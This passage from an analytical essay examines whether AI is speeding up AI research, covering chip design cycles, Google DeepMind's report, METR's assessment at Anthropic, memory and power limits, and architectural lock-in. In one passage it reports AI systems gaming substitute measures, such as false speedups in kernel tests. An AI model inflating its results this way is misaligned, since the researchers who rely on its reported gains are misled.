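Manufacturing sets a similar limit on the second loop. Suppose that designing a chip takes 18 months, and that manufacturing, testing and deploying it take another 12. If AI halves the design time, the full cycle falls from 30 months to 21.

| Design, months | Manufacture and deployment, months | Total, months | Speed of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 30 | 1 |
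| 9 | 12 | 21 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 2.5 |

If designing a chip takes 18 months and the steps after design take 12, halving the design time makes the whole cycle 1.43 times as fast, and even instant design would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Twelve months may be too short for the later steps when the chip is new. For Jalapeño, the gap between tape-out and most of the output will probably be about two years.

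The gains from a faster cycle still compound. If each generation doubles the work a chip does per watt, 30-month cycles give four generations and a 16-fold gain over ten years, while 21-month cycles give 5.7 generations and a gain of about 52-fold.

This is probably too optimistic, because some of the improvement between generations comes from finer manufacturing processes and faster memory rather than design. These become available on their suppliers' schedules. Part of Jalapeño's speed, for instance, comes from HBM4. A company that finished its designs sooner might have to wait for the next process, or release a chip with a smaller improvement.

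Large chip makers also overlap their projects. A company with several teams can release a chip every year even if each chip takes 30 months, so faster design may not lead to more frequent releases. Faster design would still help because architects wouldn't have to predict so far ahead what models will need. For example, DeepSeek dropped its limit on routing between nodes after about a year, and a chip designed around that limit could have been outdated by the time it shipped.

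### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The calculations show what could limit each loop, but they don't measure how fast AI is progressing. Google DeepMind addressed this in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives as its first finding on AI research that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration", and as its second that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

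According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

The last two percentages are compatible because they count different things. According to 虎嗅网, a Chinese business news site, Google counted a change as fully autonomous if the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instructions, and 11.9% of changes met that standard. The other 88.1% include changes that an engineer largely rewrote, but could also include changes that took only three short instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people do. It also covers only code, not decisions about which experiments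 to run or what their results mean.

On 29 November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

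Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October finding can both be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, a laboratory needs increasing research effort to keep a steady pace. AI could be a major factor by supplying much of that extra effort, without making the trend steeper. The two also cover different periods, since the report's programming data end in September, before the release of any Gemini 4 model.

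The October report is the better evidence about pace because it compares progress with an earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable measurement, at least in the published account. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release four models in five weeks by splitting its improvements across more releases. Google was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would have raised its models' performance even without help from AI. However, a steady trend in one company's index can hide a recent change, and outsiders can't examine the index.

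### A measured acceleration at Anthropic

A month after Google's report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the opposite, based on an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

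The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

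According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

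Readers can check little of this evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The published benchmark estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit AI better than open-ended research does.

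Doubling the overall pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
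2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. In the simple model with the square root, and with no extra compute for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the current figure is ten times.

She notes that Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. Self-reports are weak evidence because people may judge a tool by the tasks where it helped most.

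Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works in the other direction, estimating that labour four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess for the actual labour speedup at the time was only about 1.55 times. METR's finding therefore suggests either that there has been rapid change since then or that one of the estimates is wrong.

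The future pace of progress depends on the third step in Cotra's reasoning, which is that the gains could compound if better models keep speeding up the researchers. She argues that a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. 虎嗅网 expects an S-shaped curve instead, because developers will use up the easy improvements and AI systems that judge their own research by substitute measures will learn to exploit those measures. False speedups in kernel tests are a small example of such exploitation.

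Such disagreements predate the new data. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who expected full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, and others who saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's finding makes the second view harder to defend in Anthropic's case, while Google's report still gives it some support. The two companies use different indices, models and working methods, so they may really differ.

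Neither company has published how much of its progress comes from optimising software and chips. At Anthropic, the share may be small. A faster kernel lets the same chips perform more training operations. If METR measured compute in operations, its analysis would have counted that gain as extra compute, which METR ruled out as the explanation. Faster kernels could still have helped by reducing the chip time each experiment needed.

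### Memory, packaging and power

Even if AI makes researchers far more productive, developers still need chips and electricity. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told analysts the company would remain "supply constrained" throughout 2026. Google couldn't build data centres fast enough to meet its AI laboratory's demand.

Memory is one of the tightest constraints. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of available memory capacity. Better design can reduce how much memory each user needs, as DeepSeek did by shrinking its cached context, but it can't quickly increase how many memory chips factories produce.

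An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, the process that joins its computing circuits to stacks of memory. The International Energy Agency lists packaging, memory, power equipment and slow grid connections among the limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, which is growth of about 15% a year.

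When power is the limit, the amount of computation depends on how much work chips do per watt. If each chip generation does twice as much work per watt, as assumed earlier, 30-month cycles would give a fourfold gain over five years, and doubling the electricity would make it eightfold. With 21-month cycles and the same increase in electricity, the gain would be about 15-fold. Real growth would be lower in both cases because operators keep older machines running. Still, AI-led chip design could matter more in a power shortage, provided that factories can make enough of the new chips.

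Shortages also make small savings more valuable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in an essay discussed in Clark's AI newsletter, that compute might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. At ten times the price, a 1% saving would be worth ten times as much money, and searches that now cost more than they save could become worthwhile. But a 1% saving would still give a company that couldn't buy more chips only 1% more computing power.

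Laws could slow the software loop as well. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the US Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to build its successor. If a round of the loop took four months, the wait would stretch it to six or seven. The wait would affect the chip loops much less, because their delays are already far longer.

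### Would AI-led design lock in today's models?

The pace of progress also depends on whether developers can try new kinds of model. Using AI to tune software and chips could worsen or ease what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits existing machines.

One argument for lock-in is that the established design already has better-optimised kernels. Suppose a new kind of model needs half as much arithmetic as a transformer, but its kernels reach only 20% of the chip's peak while the transformer's reach 70%. It will run at 0.57 times the transformer's speed (2 × 20 ÷ 70), and a developer may reject it. Every improvement to transformer kernels widens the gap. Companies also usually assign their agents to the operations that take up most of the companies' running time.

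AI systems are themselves biased towards what is common. Redko and colleagues found that language models did worse than a conventional search on unusual problem sizes, and the agents that Yang and colleagues tested were weak in a kernel language that was probably rare in their training data. If agents write the best code for popular chips and operations, both will become harder to replace. Chip designers who use AI to fit circuits more closely to transformers could also make transformers harder to replace for many years, because data centres keep chips long after they are designed.

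But agents can work on the new model's kernels too. If an agent raised them from 20% to 60% of peak, the model would run 1.7 times as fast as the transformer. A small research group could never have hired enough specialists to do this by hand. Some evidence already supports this possibility. KernelEvolve's gains on one convolution were largest on Meta's own chip, which had the least mature libraries, and Codex wrote an attention kernel for Jalapeño that nobody had planned for. Work with KLineage by Zhang and colleagues, along with a small case study by Yang and colleagues, suggests that good reference material can make up for a model's lack of experience with a chip.

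Cheaper design could also help unusual chips, though less. Suppose a specialised chip costs $60 million to develop, with $40 million for design and $20 million for masks and testing, and each chip saves its owner $10,000. The owner has to deploy 6,000 chips to break even. If AI cuts the design cost by three-quarters, the break-even number falls to 3,000, and it would still be 2,000 if design were free. A small company also has to compete with the largest buyers for memory and packaging. FPGAs avoid these costs but are better suited to testing an idea than to training a large model.

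AI seems likely to weaken software lock-in before chip lock-in. An agent can write kernels for a new model architecture in hours or days, at a cost many research groups can afford. But developers will still need to train the model at large scale to learn whether it works well. While chips are scarce, each test takes capacity away from models that already have customers.
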